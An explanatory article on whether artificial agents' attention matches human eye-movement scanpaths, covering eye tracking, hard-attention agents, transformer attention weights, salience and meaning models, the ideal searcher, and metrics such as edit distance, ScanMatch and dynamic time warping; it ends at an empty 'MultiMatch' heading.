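# Do artificial agents look where people look? Comparing machine attention with human scanpaths

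## What is a scanpath, and what stands in for gaze in a machine?

A scanpath is the ordered sequence of places where a person's eyes come to rest while looking at a picture or scene. Psychologists have recorded eye movements for about a century to study how people read, search and take in pictures. Some artificial agents now also choose where to look, and many other networks contain values that engineers call attention and can display as a heat map over an image. Researchers compare these choices and heat maps with human eye movements to test whether machines and people pick out the same parts of a scene.

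*Why We Look Where We Look* (Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with one kind of agent on 147 pictures, including photographs and film stills. Each person sat 75 cm from a monitor with their chin on a rest, looked at a cross near the bottom of the screen, pressed the space bar and then viewed the picture freely for two seconds. A tracker sampled the position of their left eye 2,000 times a second. The agent also started at the bottom center. Its input was the same picture, sharp around that spot and blurrier with distance. It picked a new spot, received the picture again with that spot sharpened, and continued until it had made four choices. Each picture therefore produced about 4,000 samples of gaze position from a person and four pairs of coordinates from the agent. Once software has reduced the samples to a handful of pauses, both records are short, ordered lists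 of places.

### From eye movements to a scanpath

People look in jumps because of how the retina works. The fovea, a small area at its center, has the highest density of cones, the receptors that serve color and fine detail. It covers only one or two degrees of the visual field, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, and vision gets coarser outside it. To see something in detail a person has to point the fovea at it, and people do so roughly three times a second, according to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*. Each jump is a saccade. It lasts some 20 to 200 milliseconds and can reach 700 degrees per second. The pause between two saccades is a fixation, typically a few tenths of a second long, and nearly all visual information comes in during these pauses. Foveation is the general word for sharp vision in the middle and coarser vision toward the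 edge, whether in an eye or in the input of a model. (Why the eye picks one place over another is a separate matter, in which image features, goals and knowledge all play a part.)

Most current eye trackers film the eye under infrared light, find the center of the pupil and the reflection of the lamp on the cornea, and convert the offset between them into a point on the screen. The conversion relies on a calibration in which the person looks at known points. The tracker therefore does not record fixations directly, and Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, stress that even gaze direction is an estimate. They also describe how the pupil wobbles relative to the rest of the eye as a saccade ends, so the signal keeps moving for a moment and there is no clear-cut way to tell when the saccade stopped.

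Software then divides the stream of positions into slow stretches, or fixations, and fast ones, or saccades. Each fixation is reduced to an average position and a duration, and each saccade to a link between two fixations. The thresholds for a saccade vary between laboratories. Murlidaran and colleagues set theirs at 22 degrees per second for velocity and 4,000 degrees per second squared for acceleration, while Hooge and colleagues quote a study that required 30 degrees per second, 8,500 degrees per second squared and a displacement of at least one degree. A jump of half a degree could count as a saccade under the first set of thresholds but not the second, which would merge the two short fixations on either side of it into one long one. Hooge and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the choice of algorithm matters little if the algorithm is sensitive enough and has sensible minimums,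 above 60 milliseconds for a fixation and above one degree for a saccade.

In *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found that their definitions of the two terms varied even more widely than those in the literature. Neither background nor experience seemed to account for the differences. When human scanpaths are compared with a machine's, the choice of definition probably affects the number and length of the fixations more than their locations.

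The review *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization* (2026) defines a scanpath as a sequence of fixations, each with a location and a duration. David Noton and Lawrence Stark introduced the term in 1971 as part of a theory that an internal representation of the scene steers the eye. Today the word usually means only the recorded fixations. Comparisons with machines often omit the durations, because a model's step has no natural length in milliseconds.

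### Attention without an eye movement

People usually attend to what they are looking at, but not always. Overt attention involves moving the eyes to the thing attended, while covert attention selects something off to the side without moving them. Hermann von Helmholtz investigated covert attention in the nineteenth century by keeping his gaze on a pinhole of light in a dark room and attending to a region away from it. Psychologists now often measure it with a cueing task named after Michael Posner. In the version that *Effects of an Active Visuomotor Steering Task on Covert Attention* summarizes, a person keeps their eyes on a central arrow that points to the side where the target will appear 80% of the time, and responds faster when the arrow is right. An eye tracker would record one long fixation in the middle of the screen and would not detect the shift in attention.

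Covert attention changes how visual input is weighted without moving the sensor. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) describes it as a response to limited capacity, since the brain cannot process everything that lands on the retina and must select. In recordings from macaque monkeys, some neurons in the visual area V4 respond to a patch of the visual field about five degrees wide. With two objects in the patch, such a neuron fires at about the average of its rates for each object alone. When the monkey attends to one of them, the neuron fires almost as if the other were absent, though both are still in the patch.

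A fixation is thus an imperfect but fairly good proxy for attention. Hooge and colleagues quote the reading researcher Keith Rayner, who held that in most such tasks attention is either at the point of gaze or has just moved to the target of the next saccade.

### Four things that papers call a machine's attention

The same word covers four different readouts in the machine literature. The table sets them beside a human scanpath.

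| Record | Order in time? | Limits what the viewer or model can see? | Where the record comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scanpath | Yes | Yes, fine detail is available only near the fixation | Estimated from film of the eye |
| Locations chosen by a hard-attention agent | Yes, one per step | Yes | Logged inside the model, as its own actions |
| Attention weights | No | No, all parts of the image can contribute | Measured inside the model |
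| Attribution map | No, one map per input | No | Computed from outside, after the fact |
| Points a vision-language model names | No, at most a ranking | No | Reported by the model as text |

In hard attention, the agent selects a location at each step and receives only a limited view around it. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2014) describes the best-known early version. At each step, a sensor extracts a small patch around the current location, and in some versions wider, coarser patches around it as well. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, combines this glimpse with the information from earlier ones. The agent then draws its next location at random from a learned distribution that depends on the updated state. After the last glimpse, it names the object.

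The agent sees too little in one glimpse to classify digits reliably. On 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, a single 8 by 8 glimpse at a random place gave an error rate of 42.85%. Two glimpses lowered it to 6.27%, and six to 1.29%. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes a more recent agent of this family, which makes twelve fixations per image and can combine a sharp central crop with a blurry surround.

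Transformers, the networks behind most current language and vision-language models, compute attention weights. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It cuts the image into patches and represents each patch, like each piece of text, as a vector. Inside one attention head, one of many units that work in parallel, the piece being processed has a query vector q, and every piece j it can draw on has a key vector kⱼ. The weight on piece j is exp(q·kⱼ/√d) divided by the sum of that expression over all those pieces, where d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to one, and in principle none is exactly zero, so a low weight reduces a patch's contribution in that head without hiding the patch from the model. The weights also don't move from place to place as an eye does. The layers run one after another, but each can draw on the whole image.

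A large model has thousands of such heads, so researchers have to choose which to plot. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, prompted the model Qwen3-VL to search for an object and read the weights from the object's name to the image patches in layers 26 to 44 of 64. Zhang subtracted the corresponding weights for the rest of the prompt, counted heads with concentrated weights more heavily in the average, and blanked two corners where weights are high regardless of the picture. Zhang chose those layers because they correlated best with human fixations in a pilot on 54 images. That is a reasonable way to find a signal, and the main analysis excluded the pilot images, but the resulting map is one of many possible maps and was selected using human gaze data. If attention weights have a human counterpart at all, it is closer to covert attention than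 to gaze, since covert attention also changes how much an input counts without moving the sensor.

An attribution map shows how much each image region affects a network's output. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods for making these maps into three families. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share. The network uses none of these maps, and it receives every pixel at full sharpness. Beylier and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for such a map and that different methods can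 produce different maps. Attribution maps are usually called "saliency maps", which is confusing because vision scientists use that term for a map of how much each region stands out by color, brightness or orientation. This second kind of map, a salience map, describes the image and needs no trained network.

A researcher can also ask a VLM where it would look. Zhang's search prompt told the model to point to the target if it was clearly visible, and otherwise to list every location it would examine before deciding, ranked "from most to least likely". Zhang collected 20 answers per image and kept the top five points of each. *UIGaze* (Song, Lee and Seo, 2026) asked nine VLMs for 30 to 50 gaze points on screenshots, each with an intensity, and blurred the points into a single map without any order. In both studies the model had the whole image before it named any point. Zhang noticed that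 when the target was missing from a scene, Qwen often concluded that it was absent before listing places where it might have been, whereas a person has to look at those places to reach that conclusion.

Only the hard-attention agent's locations are a close counterpart of a scanpath, because each location determines what the agent sees next, and what it sees shapes its next choice, as with an eye. The agent misses information if it chooses poorly, whereas a VLM loses no information by naming a poor point, and an attribution map can be wrong without affecting the network's behavior. The agent of Murlidaran and colleagues has a similar design, but uses blur instead of a hard crop.

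The likeness is still only partial. An agent of this sort has no eye muscles, and it often makes a fixed number of fixations, whereas a person may stop when they have seen enough. In Murlidaran and colleagues' agent, the sharpness at any point of the image is α/(α + θ), where θ is the distance in degrees to the *nearest* fixation so far and α sets how fast sharpness falls off. Every spot the agent has visited therefore stays sharp, but a person sees a spot coarsely again once the eye leaves and keeps the detail only in memory.

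The phrase "attention trajectory" is also ambiguous. It can mean movement from one fixation to the next within an episode, as in a scanpath, but Beylier and colleagues use it for change over training. They compute attribution maps for a fixed set of inputs (50 in their main setting) at successive stages of an agent's training, then add up the relevance that falls on each object, such as the ball or the paddle in the video game Pong. The trajectory is the change in each object's share of relevance as the agent learns. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also looks at change over training, but compares maps from several checkpoints by eye. The maps of an agent rewarded for curiosity came to concentrate on platform edges and collectible items, while those of a standard agent stayed diffuse. Neither result shows the order in which an agent inspects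 a scene.

### Task-trained and gaze-trained models

A model may look where people look simply because somebody trained it to. Gaze-trained models learn from recorded human eye movements. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026), for example, predicts a scanpath piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. For search tasks, its prompt includes the target, such as a clock. Task-trained models learn only from success at a task. The agents of Mnih and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues are rewarded for naming the object correctly. The agent of Murlidaran and colleagues is rewarded when a new fixation brings its description of the blurred picture closer to its description of the sharp one.

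Gaze-trained and task-trained models can both output an ordered list of fixations, but a resemblance to human gaze shows different things in each case. A gaze-trained model is trained to resemble people, so a good score shows that human gaze is regular enough to predict, but not how that regularity arises. Murlidaran and colleagues make this point about earlier gaze-trained models, which perform no perceptual task and do not have foveated vision. A task-trained model is not rewarded for looking where people look, so any human-like fixations must come from the task, the limits of the sensor, the images, or whatever the network had learned beforehand. A researcher can then change the task or the blur, train the model again, and see whether the resemblance remains.

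That last source, earlier learning, makes the distinction less clear. The agent of Murlidaran and colleagues never trained on human fixations, but human data influenced it in other ways. The researchers recorded the fixations of a separate group of 20 people and tuned the agent's blur so that it described scenes about as accurately as those people did when it followed their fixations. Its descriptions come from a ready-made VLM, and such models learn from captions and other text that people wrote. People tend to write about what they notice, so some human priorities may reach the agent through language. Murlidaran and colleagues regard language as just a convenient way to represent what a scene means, and expect visual representations with the same content to give similar fixations, except on text. That seems plausible, but it is still a prediction.

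General-purpose VLMs fit neither label well. Zhang notes that they do not typically train on human gaze, but the makers of the two models in that study do not fully disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it included the test images. A match between the models' points and human fixations would suggest that a model can learn where people look without gaze recordings. It would be much weaker evidence that human-like looking develops from the need to see, because these models get the whole image at once and never have to look for anything.

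## What determines where people look?

A person's scanpath depends on both the picture and what the person wants to find out from it. Alfred Yarbus showed this in a book published in English in 1967. He recorded one person's eye movements during seven three-minute viewings of Ilya Repin's painting *They Did Not Expect Him*, in which a revolutionary returns to his family from exile. The first viewing had no task. In the other six, the viewer had to judge how well off the family was, give the people's ages, guess what they had been doing before the visitor came in, remember their clothes, remember where everything stood, and estimate how long the man had been away. The fixations clustered on the people for the questions about age, clothes and absence, and spread over the room for the other questions.

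In *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026) repeated the experiment with 144 people, who could look for as long as they liked. With no question to answer, people spent about a third of their time on the background, which covers 56.5% of the painting. When they had to estimate how long the man had been away, they spent more than half their time looking at him. Viewing times differed between every pair of tasks, enough for a simple classifier to identify the task from them in about half of all cases, compared with one in seven by chance. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so familiarity with the painting could explain some of these differences. But it can't easily explain why people studied the furniture in the fourth and sixth tasks and nearly ignored it in the third, fifth and seventh.

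The instruction to "just look" gives less stable results. In an earlier replication with 17 people, viewers without a question spent almost no time on the background. Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues (2011) argue in *Eye guidance in natural vision* that people in free viewing still have a task, but they choose it themselves and the experimenter doesn't know what it is. Most comparisons between machines and people use free viewing, so they share this uncertainty. The task may also affect some parts of a scanpath more than others. *The Changing Landscape* describes a replication in which the task changed where people fixated but not for how long.

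### Scanpath theory

Noton and Stark, who introduced the term scanpath, thought that the order of fixations reflects how the brain stores a picture. In *Eye Movements and Visual Perception* (1971), they proposed that an object is remembered as a "feature ring", in which features, such as the corners in a drawing, are linked by the eye movements that lead from one to the next. To recognize the object, a person would repeat these eye movements and check each feature in turn.

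They tested this with large, faint line drawings, which forced people to point the fovea at every part they wanted to see. People first viewed five drawings for 20 seconds each, then saw the same five mixed with five new ones for five seconds each. During the first viewing, a typical viewer kept returning to one path of about ten fixations, which took up 25 to 35% of the viewing time. When a drawing reappeared, the viewer's first few eye movements followed the old path in about 65% of viewings. Paths differed between people for the same drawing and between drawings for the same person, so neither the drawing nor a fixed habit alone could explain them.

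Noton and Stark judged the similarity of the paths by eye. *Comparing Scanpaths During Scene Encoding and Recognition* (2012) measured it, using the eye movements of 21 students who studied 45 photographs for three seconds each and later had to pick them out from 45 new ones. Two scanpaths were most alike when they came from the same person looking at the same photograph. But if people recognize a picture by replaying a path, they should replay it more faithfully when they recognize the picture than when they fail to. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity in position averaged 0.87 for correct answers and 0.86 for misses, a difference that was not reliable. Only the sequence of fixation durations was reliably more similar for correct answers (0.70 against 0.66). People do repeat their scanpaths, but probably not because the path is stored as part of the memory.

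### Salience and the case against it

Another tradition starts from the image. In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (1998), Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur described a program that chooses places to attend to without recognizing anything. It works in five steps:

1. Measure brightness, color and orientation across the whole image, at several scales.
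2. Calculate how much each place differs from its surroundings, and let neighboring places compete so that isolated differences stand out. This gives one map per feature.
3. Add the maps together, with weights, into a single salience map.
4. Attend to the highest peak.
5. Suppress that peak for a while and return to step 4.

The model finds a red item among green ones on the first attempt. When only a combination of features distinguishes the target, the model needs more attempts as the number of other items grows, and people also take longer.

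Salience predicts fixations less well on photographs. Tatler and colleagues collected studies that compared the salience of fixated places with that of control places, using the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated place has a higher value than a randomly chosen control place, so 0.5 is chance. Salience scored between 0.55 and 0.65. The positions of objects predicted fixations better, and so did a model based only on how people tend to move their eyes, with no information about the picture. Some of salience's success may be due to objects, since they tend to have edges and contrast.

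The evidence against salience models is stronger when people have a task. In one experiment that Tatler and colleagues describe, people walked through a virtual environment, bumping into some obstacles and avoiding others. They directed 15% of their fixations to the background, whereas the salience model predicted more than 70%. They also looked at the middle of an object when they had to approach it and at its edge when they had to avoid it. Ball players look at the spot where the ball is about to bounce, and cooks look at the empty patch of counter where they are about to put something down, although nothing in the image marks either place at that moment. People divided their fixations about equally between relevant and irrelevant objects before they started making a sandwich, but directed nearly all of them to relevant objects once they had started.

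These habits are partly learned. People new to a task with a mouse-like control followed the cursor with their eyes, but after about 20 minutes their eyes moved about 0.4 seconds ahead of it. *Real-world visual search goes beyond eye movements* summarizes a review of everyday behavior by Mary Hayhoe and Dana Ballard, who hold that each fixation in active tasks like these has an identifiable purpose, which is often not the case when people view pictures on a screen.

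Tatler and colleagues accept that salient things, such as sudden onsets, new objects and items with a unique color, can attract the eyes, and that people need some mechanism to alert them to the unexpected. But they object to treating salience as the default explanation of gaze and adding goals later as a correction. They favor models in which people look where the information is most valuable to the task.

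### Priority and meaning

Many researchers now combine these influences in a priority map, which shows how strongly each location competes for the next fixation. The best-known account of this kind for search is Jeremy Wolfe's Guided Search. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that shape the map in the current version of Guided Search: salience, the features of the target, the layout of the scene, the history of earlier searches and the value of the items.

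Zhang and colleagues also asked 1,250 people whether a display of 4 to 256 items contained a solid yellow square (or, in three-dimensional scenes, a yellow cube). Response times barely rose with the number of items when nothing else was yellow, but rose clearly when the other items were yellow circles and blue squares. According to Guided Search, this happens because knowing the color raises the priority of everything yellow, which singles out the target in the first display but can leave dozens of candidates in the second. The experiment recorded key presses rather than eye movements, so it measured how hard the search was but not where people looked.

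John Henderson and Taylor Hayes proposed that meaning guides the eyes when a scene has no target. They cut each picture into overlapping circular patches and asked people to rate how informative or recognizable each patch was, without showing them the whole scene. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* describes a version in which three people rated each patch and the overlap gave every region 27 ratings. The ratings were then smoothed into a meaning map. Meaning maps predicted fixations better than a simple salience model did, and Henderson and Hayes concluded that meaning, rather than features a computer can calculate from the image, controls gaze.

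*Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements* argues that a simple salience model is a weak baseline for judging meaning maps. In a comparison with a wider range of models, neural networks trained on gaze data explained fixations as well as meaning maps or better. This undercuts the claim that only human judgments of meaning can predict gaze so well. Meaning may still matter, because a network trained on fixations will learn whatever features correlate with them. *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* examined three such networks, including DeepGaze II, and found that their predictions mostly tracked high-level meaning and low-level salience.

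A better test is to change the meaning of a scene and see whether people's gaze changes. People look differently at an object that doesn't belong in its scene, but not in the way meaning maps predict, even when the maps take the scene into account. So meaning very likely affects where people look, but patch ratings measure it imperfectly.

Even a good predictor of this kind does worse when the task changes. *Task-dependence in scene perception* tested DeepGaze II on people who viewed pictures with different questions in mind. Its advantage over a uniform prediction was about 0.7 bits per fixation when people were guessing the country, 0.5 when they were guessing the time and 0.4 when they were counting people. This means the model rated the fixated places about 1.6 times as likely as a uniform prediction would in the country task, and 1.3 times in the counting task.

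### The ideal searcher

All these maps predict where people look. Another approach is to work out where people *should* look, given their eyesight, and compare that with where they do look. Najemnik and Geisler (2005) did this in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search* for a person looking for a small striped patch hidden in visual noise. The patch could be at any of 85 places in a circle 15 degrees wide.

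The calculation requires a measure of how well the person sees. Najemnik and Geisler had each observer look steadily at the center while the patch appeared for a quarter of a second at a known place, and measured how often the observer detected it. From these detection rates they derived a visibility, d′, for every distance from the point of gaze. This signal-to-noise ratio is high at the fovea and falls steeply outside it.

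The ideal searcher starts with equal belief in all 85 places. At each fixation it compares every place with a template of the target, which gives a noisy response W(i,t) for place i at fixation t. It then updates its belief that the target is at i:

p(i) ∝ prior(i) · exp( Σₜ d′(i,t)² · W(i,t) )

and rescales the results to add up to one. Because d′ is squared, a response from a place near the fovea counts for far more than one from the periphery. (This is the formula for noise that changes between fixations. Fixed noise, as in the experiment, needs a longer one, but the predictions are similar.) If the belief in one place passes a threshold, the search ends there. Otherwise, the searcher considers every possible next fixation k and chooses the one with the largest value of

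Σᵢ p(i) · P(correct | target at i, eyes at k)

which is the probability of naming the right place after that eye movement.

The best place to look is sometimes between possible target locations rather than at the most likely one. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.4 of being at A and 0.3 each of being at B or C, which are side by side. The searcher will identify the target with probability 0.9 if it is near the new fixation and 0.5 if it isn't. Looking at A gives a 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 probability of identifying the target, while looking between B and C gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The ideal searcher therefore looks between B and C, even though the target is unlikely to be at that exact spot, and people sometimes do the same.

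People needed almost as few fixations as the ideal searcher. They did much better than a searcher that updated its probabilities perfectly but chose fixations at random, even one that never fixated the same place twice. The most common saccade length was about 3 degrees for both people and the ideal searcher, compared with 7 for the random searcher. The main observers were Najemnik and Geisler themselves, but a third person who didn't know the purpose of the study performed similarly.

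It is less certain that people calculate anything like the expected gain. A simpler searcher that always looks at the most likely target location needed only 0.5 to 2 more fixations than the ideal one, so the number of fixations alone can hardly distinguish the two. Najemnik and Geisler point instead to the locations of the fixations, which formed a ring, densest about 5 degrees from the center of the display, for people and the ideal searcher but not for the simpler one. Later work suggests that people's efficiency has limits. In some experiments, they failed to adjust their strategy from trial to trial when the target became harder to see in the periphery. Ghahghaei and Verghese (2015), in *Efficient saccade planning requires time and clear choices*, found that conditions with more efficient saccades also had longer delays before the eyes moved, which suggests that choosing an informative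 place to look takes deliberate planning.

### Regularities that a model should reproduce

Human gaze shows some regularities across many pictures, and researchers use them to test models. The strongest is center bias, the tendency of fixations to cluster near the middle of an image, whatever it shows. In one analysis cited by Tatler and colleagues, center bias accounted for between 34 and 56% of eye movements. They propose that it arises because photographers put what matters in the middle and because the monitor's frame draws gaze inward. The bias is weaker in continuous film but doesn't disappear. Experiments can add to it by starting each trial with a marker at the center, as many do. Murlidaran and colleagues avoided this by starting at the bottom of the screen. Center bias isn't universal, since fixations in Najemnik and Geisler's search task formed a ring. Where it does occur, it can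 also inflate a model's score.

In simple laboratory tasks, people are slower to return to a place they have just attended to. This effect is called inhibition of return, and it is why Itti and colleagues built suppression into their model. When viewing photographs, however, people go back to recently fixated places as often as would be expected without this effect. One experiment found that people paused longer before going back but didn't go back less often. People searching for a target rarely revisit a place. The ideal searcher behaves the same way without any special rule, because each unsuccessful inspection lowers its estimate of the probability that the target is there or nearby. A model that never revisits a place would therefore resemble a person searching more than a person viewing a photograph.

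Human saccades are mostly short, with a long tail of larger ones. Tatler and colleagues compared 39,638 saccades from 22 people viewing 120 photographs with the same number from the salience model. The model's saccades were too long, because its resolution is the same across the whole image and it doesn't favor nearby peaks. People also make more horizontal than vertical saccades when viewing pictures, especially landscapes. Viewing tends to change over time, from long saccades and short fixations, as if people were surveying the scene, to shorter saccades and longer fixations as they inspect the details. People also agree more about the first few places to look than about later ones.

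Where people look depends partly on what a scene contains. The 50 viewers in the study by Murlidaran and colleagues looked at people more than at anything else, and at text more than at regions that were merely salient. They also favored objects that mattered for understanding the scene. In pictures with people, these were typically objects that somebody was holding or looking at. Several models now reproduce some of these patterns.

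A model of the average viewer will still miss stable differences between individuals. In the study of 45 photographs, students' average fixation durations while memorizing the pictures correlated at 0.84 with their averages in the later test. Durations were more alike when one person viewed two different pictures than when two people viewed the same picture. Fixation positions were also more alike when one person saw a picture twice than when two people saw it. Researchers use the human ceiling, the agreement between different people viewing the same image, as the reference for a good model score. *Comparing Scanpaths During Scene Encoding and Recognition* treats it as the limit only for a model of the average viewer. A model of one particular person could in principle exceed it.

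### What gaze leaves out

Attention usually reaches a place before the eyes do. In a well-known 1996 experiment, Heiner Deubel and Werner Schneider asked people to prepare a saccade to one position in a row of characters, and briefly showed a letter for them to identify before their eyes moved. People identified the letter best when it appeared where the saccade was about to land, although an eye tracker would still record the old fixation at that moment.

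The eyes also stop at places that a person may have no interest in. Tatler and colleagues describe people whose eyes paused briefly as they turned from one side of a room to the other, at points where there was nothing particular to see. In an experiment in which people moved an object past an obstacle, gaze only needed to land within about 3 degrees of the obstacle, and people didn't correct the error. The exact point of a fixation can therefore suggest more precision than the person needed.

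With small pictures, attention may move while the eyes hardly do. Noton and Stark report an experiment in which Lloyd Kaufman and Whitman Richards showed people simple figures, such as a drawing of a cube, that fit into a single fixation. At ten random moments they asked the viewer where he thought he was looking, and at ten others they recorded where his eyes were. The answers ranged over the whole figure, while the measured fixations stayed near its center. Noton and Stark took the answers as a sign of where attention was. That is reasonable, but the answers and the recordings came from different moments, and people may be poor at judging where their eyes point.

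## How is the similarity of two scanpaths calculated?

Measures of similarity can give different results for the same two scanpaths because each measure depends on only some properties of a path. Suppose a person looking at a picture 400 pixels wide and 400 high fixates (100, 100), then (300, 100), then (300, 300), where the coordinates are pixels from the left and top edges. An agent fixates the same three points in a different order: (100, 100), (300, 300), (300, 100). The person goes right and then down, while the agent goes diagonally to the bottom right and then up. Some measures rate these two scanpaths as identical and others as quite different.

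### Summary statistics

The simplest method describes each path with a few numbers and compares them. One is saccade length, the straight-line distance between successive fixations. The person's two saccades are both 200 pixels long, and the agent's are 283 and 200. Another is turning angle, the change in direction between one saccade u and the next saccade v, which equals arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)). The person's path turns by 90 degrees and the agent's by 135. Two saccades are too few to characterize a person or an agent, so researchers usually pool these values over many pictures and viewers and compare the distributions.

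The review *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization* lists many other statistics of this kind. The convex hull is the smallest polygon without dents that contains every fixation. Its area is 20,000 square pixels for both paths in the example. A single stray fixation near a corner can inflate this area. The K coefficient compares each fixation's duration with the length of the next saccade, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages. It is positive when people make long fixations and short saccades to inspect details, and negative when they survey a scene.

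Researchers can calculate saccade lengths and turning angles without knowing what the picture shows. Rotating the agent's whole path by 90 degrees would leave both unchanged, though the agent would look at different things. These statistics can show that an agent moves its gaze as people do, but researchers need other measures to tell whether it looks at the same places.

### Letters and edits

String-edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, treats a scanpath as a word. The researcher lays a grid over the picture, gives each cell a letter and writes down the letter of each fixation in turn. With a two-by-two grid whose cells are A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row, the person's path is ABD and the agent's is ADB. The distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into the other. A computer finds it by filling in a table,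 where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the two letters match and 1 if they don't, and the first row and column count up from 0. ABD becomes ADB with two substitutions, or by deleting the B and inserting it again at the end, so the distance is 2. Researchers often divide by the length of the longer word, which gives 0.67. The Damerau-Levenshtein variant also counts a swap of neighboring letters as one edit, which reduces the distance to 1.

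Insertions and deletions matter because two people may follow the same route while one of them makes an extra fixation. *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (2024) describes a stricter measure, the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two words of equal length differ. ABCDEF and ZABCDE have a Hamming distance of 6 because they differ at every position, but their string-edit distance is 2 because inserting a Z at the front of the first and deleting its F gives the second.

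A plain edit distance has two weaknesses. Fixations at 199 and 201 pixels from the left get different letters if a grid line runs between them, and a fixation in the next cell counts as just as wrong as one on the far side of the picture. ScanMatch, a method from 2010, reduces the second problem and softens the first. It gives every pair of cells a score S, which is positive for cells that are close together and negative for distant ones. The threshold is typically two standard deviations of the saccade lengths in the experiment. The scores can also reflect meaning, so that two faces at opposite ends of a picture count as similar. ScanMatch then lines up the words with the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare DNA sequences. This algorithm looks for the highest total score rather than the lowest cost:

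F(i, j) = max{ F(i−1, j−1) + S(aᵢ, bⱼ), F(i−1, j) − g, F(i, j−1) − g }

The penalty g applies to each letter in one word that is not paired with a letter in the other. Dividing the total by the highest possible score for the longer word gives identical paths a score of 1.

In the example, suppose S falls linearly from 1 for the same cell to 0 for cells 250 pixels apart. Neighboring cells, with centers 200 pixels apart, score 0.2. With no gap penalty, the best alignment pairs the As and the Ds and leaves each B unpaired. It scores 2 out of 3, or 0.67. If each gap subtracts 0.5, that alignment scores only 1. The best alignment then pairs A with A, B with D, and D with B, for a total of 1.4 out of 3, or 0.47. The same two paths can look fairly similar or fairly different depending on a penalty that papers may not report prominently.

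The letters can also stand for regions other than grid cells. In *Scanpath Prediction on Information Visualisations*, Wang, Bâce and Bulling (2021) gave each part of a chart, such as the title, the legend or an axis, its own letter and aligned the words in the same way. They call the result the Sequence Score. In *Pathformer3D* (2024), the letters stand for clusters of fixations. Both approaches avoid arbitrary grid lines, but somebody has to label the regions or decide how to form the clusters.

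### Distances between coordinates

Other measures use the coordinates directly. The most obvious one pairs fixations by their order in each path and averages the distances between them. For the two example paths, the distances are 0, 200 and 200 pixels, an average of 133. Zanca, Serchi and colleagues (2018), in *FixaTons*, point out that this measure requires paths of equal length and that a delay of one fixation ruins the score, as it does for the Hamming distance.

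Linear distance, which Mannan and colleagues introduced in 1995, instead pairs each fixation in either path with the nearest one in the other. D is the square root of the mean squared distance between pairs, divided by the picture's diagonal. The score is 100 × (1 − D/Dᵣ), where Dᵣ is the value of D for random paths. Every fixation in the example has an exact counterpart, so D is 0 and the score is 100. Linear distance ignores order, so a path and its reversal would also score 100.

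Dynamic time warping keeps the order but allows the two paths to proceed at different speeds. It matches the first fixations with each other and the last with each other. In between, one fixation may match several in the other path, but the matching may never go backward. Among all such matchings, warping picks the one with the smallest total distance. If d(i, j) is the distance between human fixation i and agent fixation j, the running total is

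T(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ T(i−1, j), T(i, j−1), T(i−1, j−1) }

The table shows the distance in pixels, followed by the running total in bold.

| | Agent 1 (100, 100) | Agent 2 (300, 300) | Agent 3 (300, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 (100, 100) | 0, **0** | 283, **283** | 200, **483** |
| Human 2 (300, 100) | 200, **200** | 200, **200** | 0, **200** |
| Human 3 (300, 300) | 283, **483** | 0, **200** | 200, **400** |

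The middle cell, for instance, adds its own 200 to 0, the smallest of the totals above it, to its left and diagonally above left. The warping distance is the total in the bottom right corner, 400 pixels. Several routes through the table reach that total. One pairs the fixations strictly in order, and another matches the person's second fixation with both of the agent's last two. Both include the 200 pixels between the two final fixations, because warping has to match the ends. If the agent had followed the person's scanpath but fixated (100, 100) twice, the distance would be 0.

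The discrete Fréchet distance also uses the best matching, but it equals the longest link in that matching rather than the sum of all links. In the example, it is 200 pixels. One badly placed fixation can determine the whole result, whereas in warping it adds to a total. Neither measure accounts for fixation durations in its basic form. *EyeFormer* (2024) includes a version of warping that does, but any such version requires choosing how many milliseconds of difference in duration count as much as one pixel of distance.

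Time-delay embedding compares short stretches instead of whole paths. It cuts both paths into all windows of k successive fixations, finds the most similar human window for each of the agent's windows, and averages the distances. With k = 1, order doesn't matter and the distance in the example is 0. With k = 2, the agent's first window, (100, 100) to (300, 300), is 200 pixels from the closest human window and its second is 283 pixels away, so the average is 241. Because each window can find its match anywhere in the human path, an agent that reproduces parts of that path too early or too late still gets a good score. Zanca and colleagues also define a scaled version, which divides the coordinates by the longer side of the picture, averages over window lengths and converts the result to a similarity, exp(−average distance). With windows of one and two fixations, the agent scores 0.74 on a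 scale where 1 is identical.

### MultiMatch

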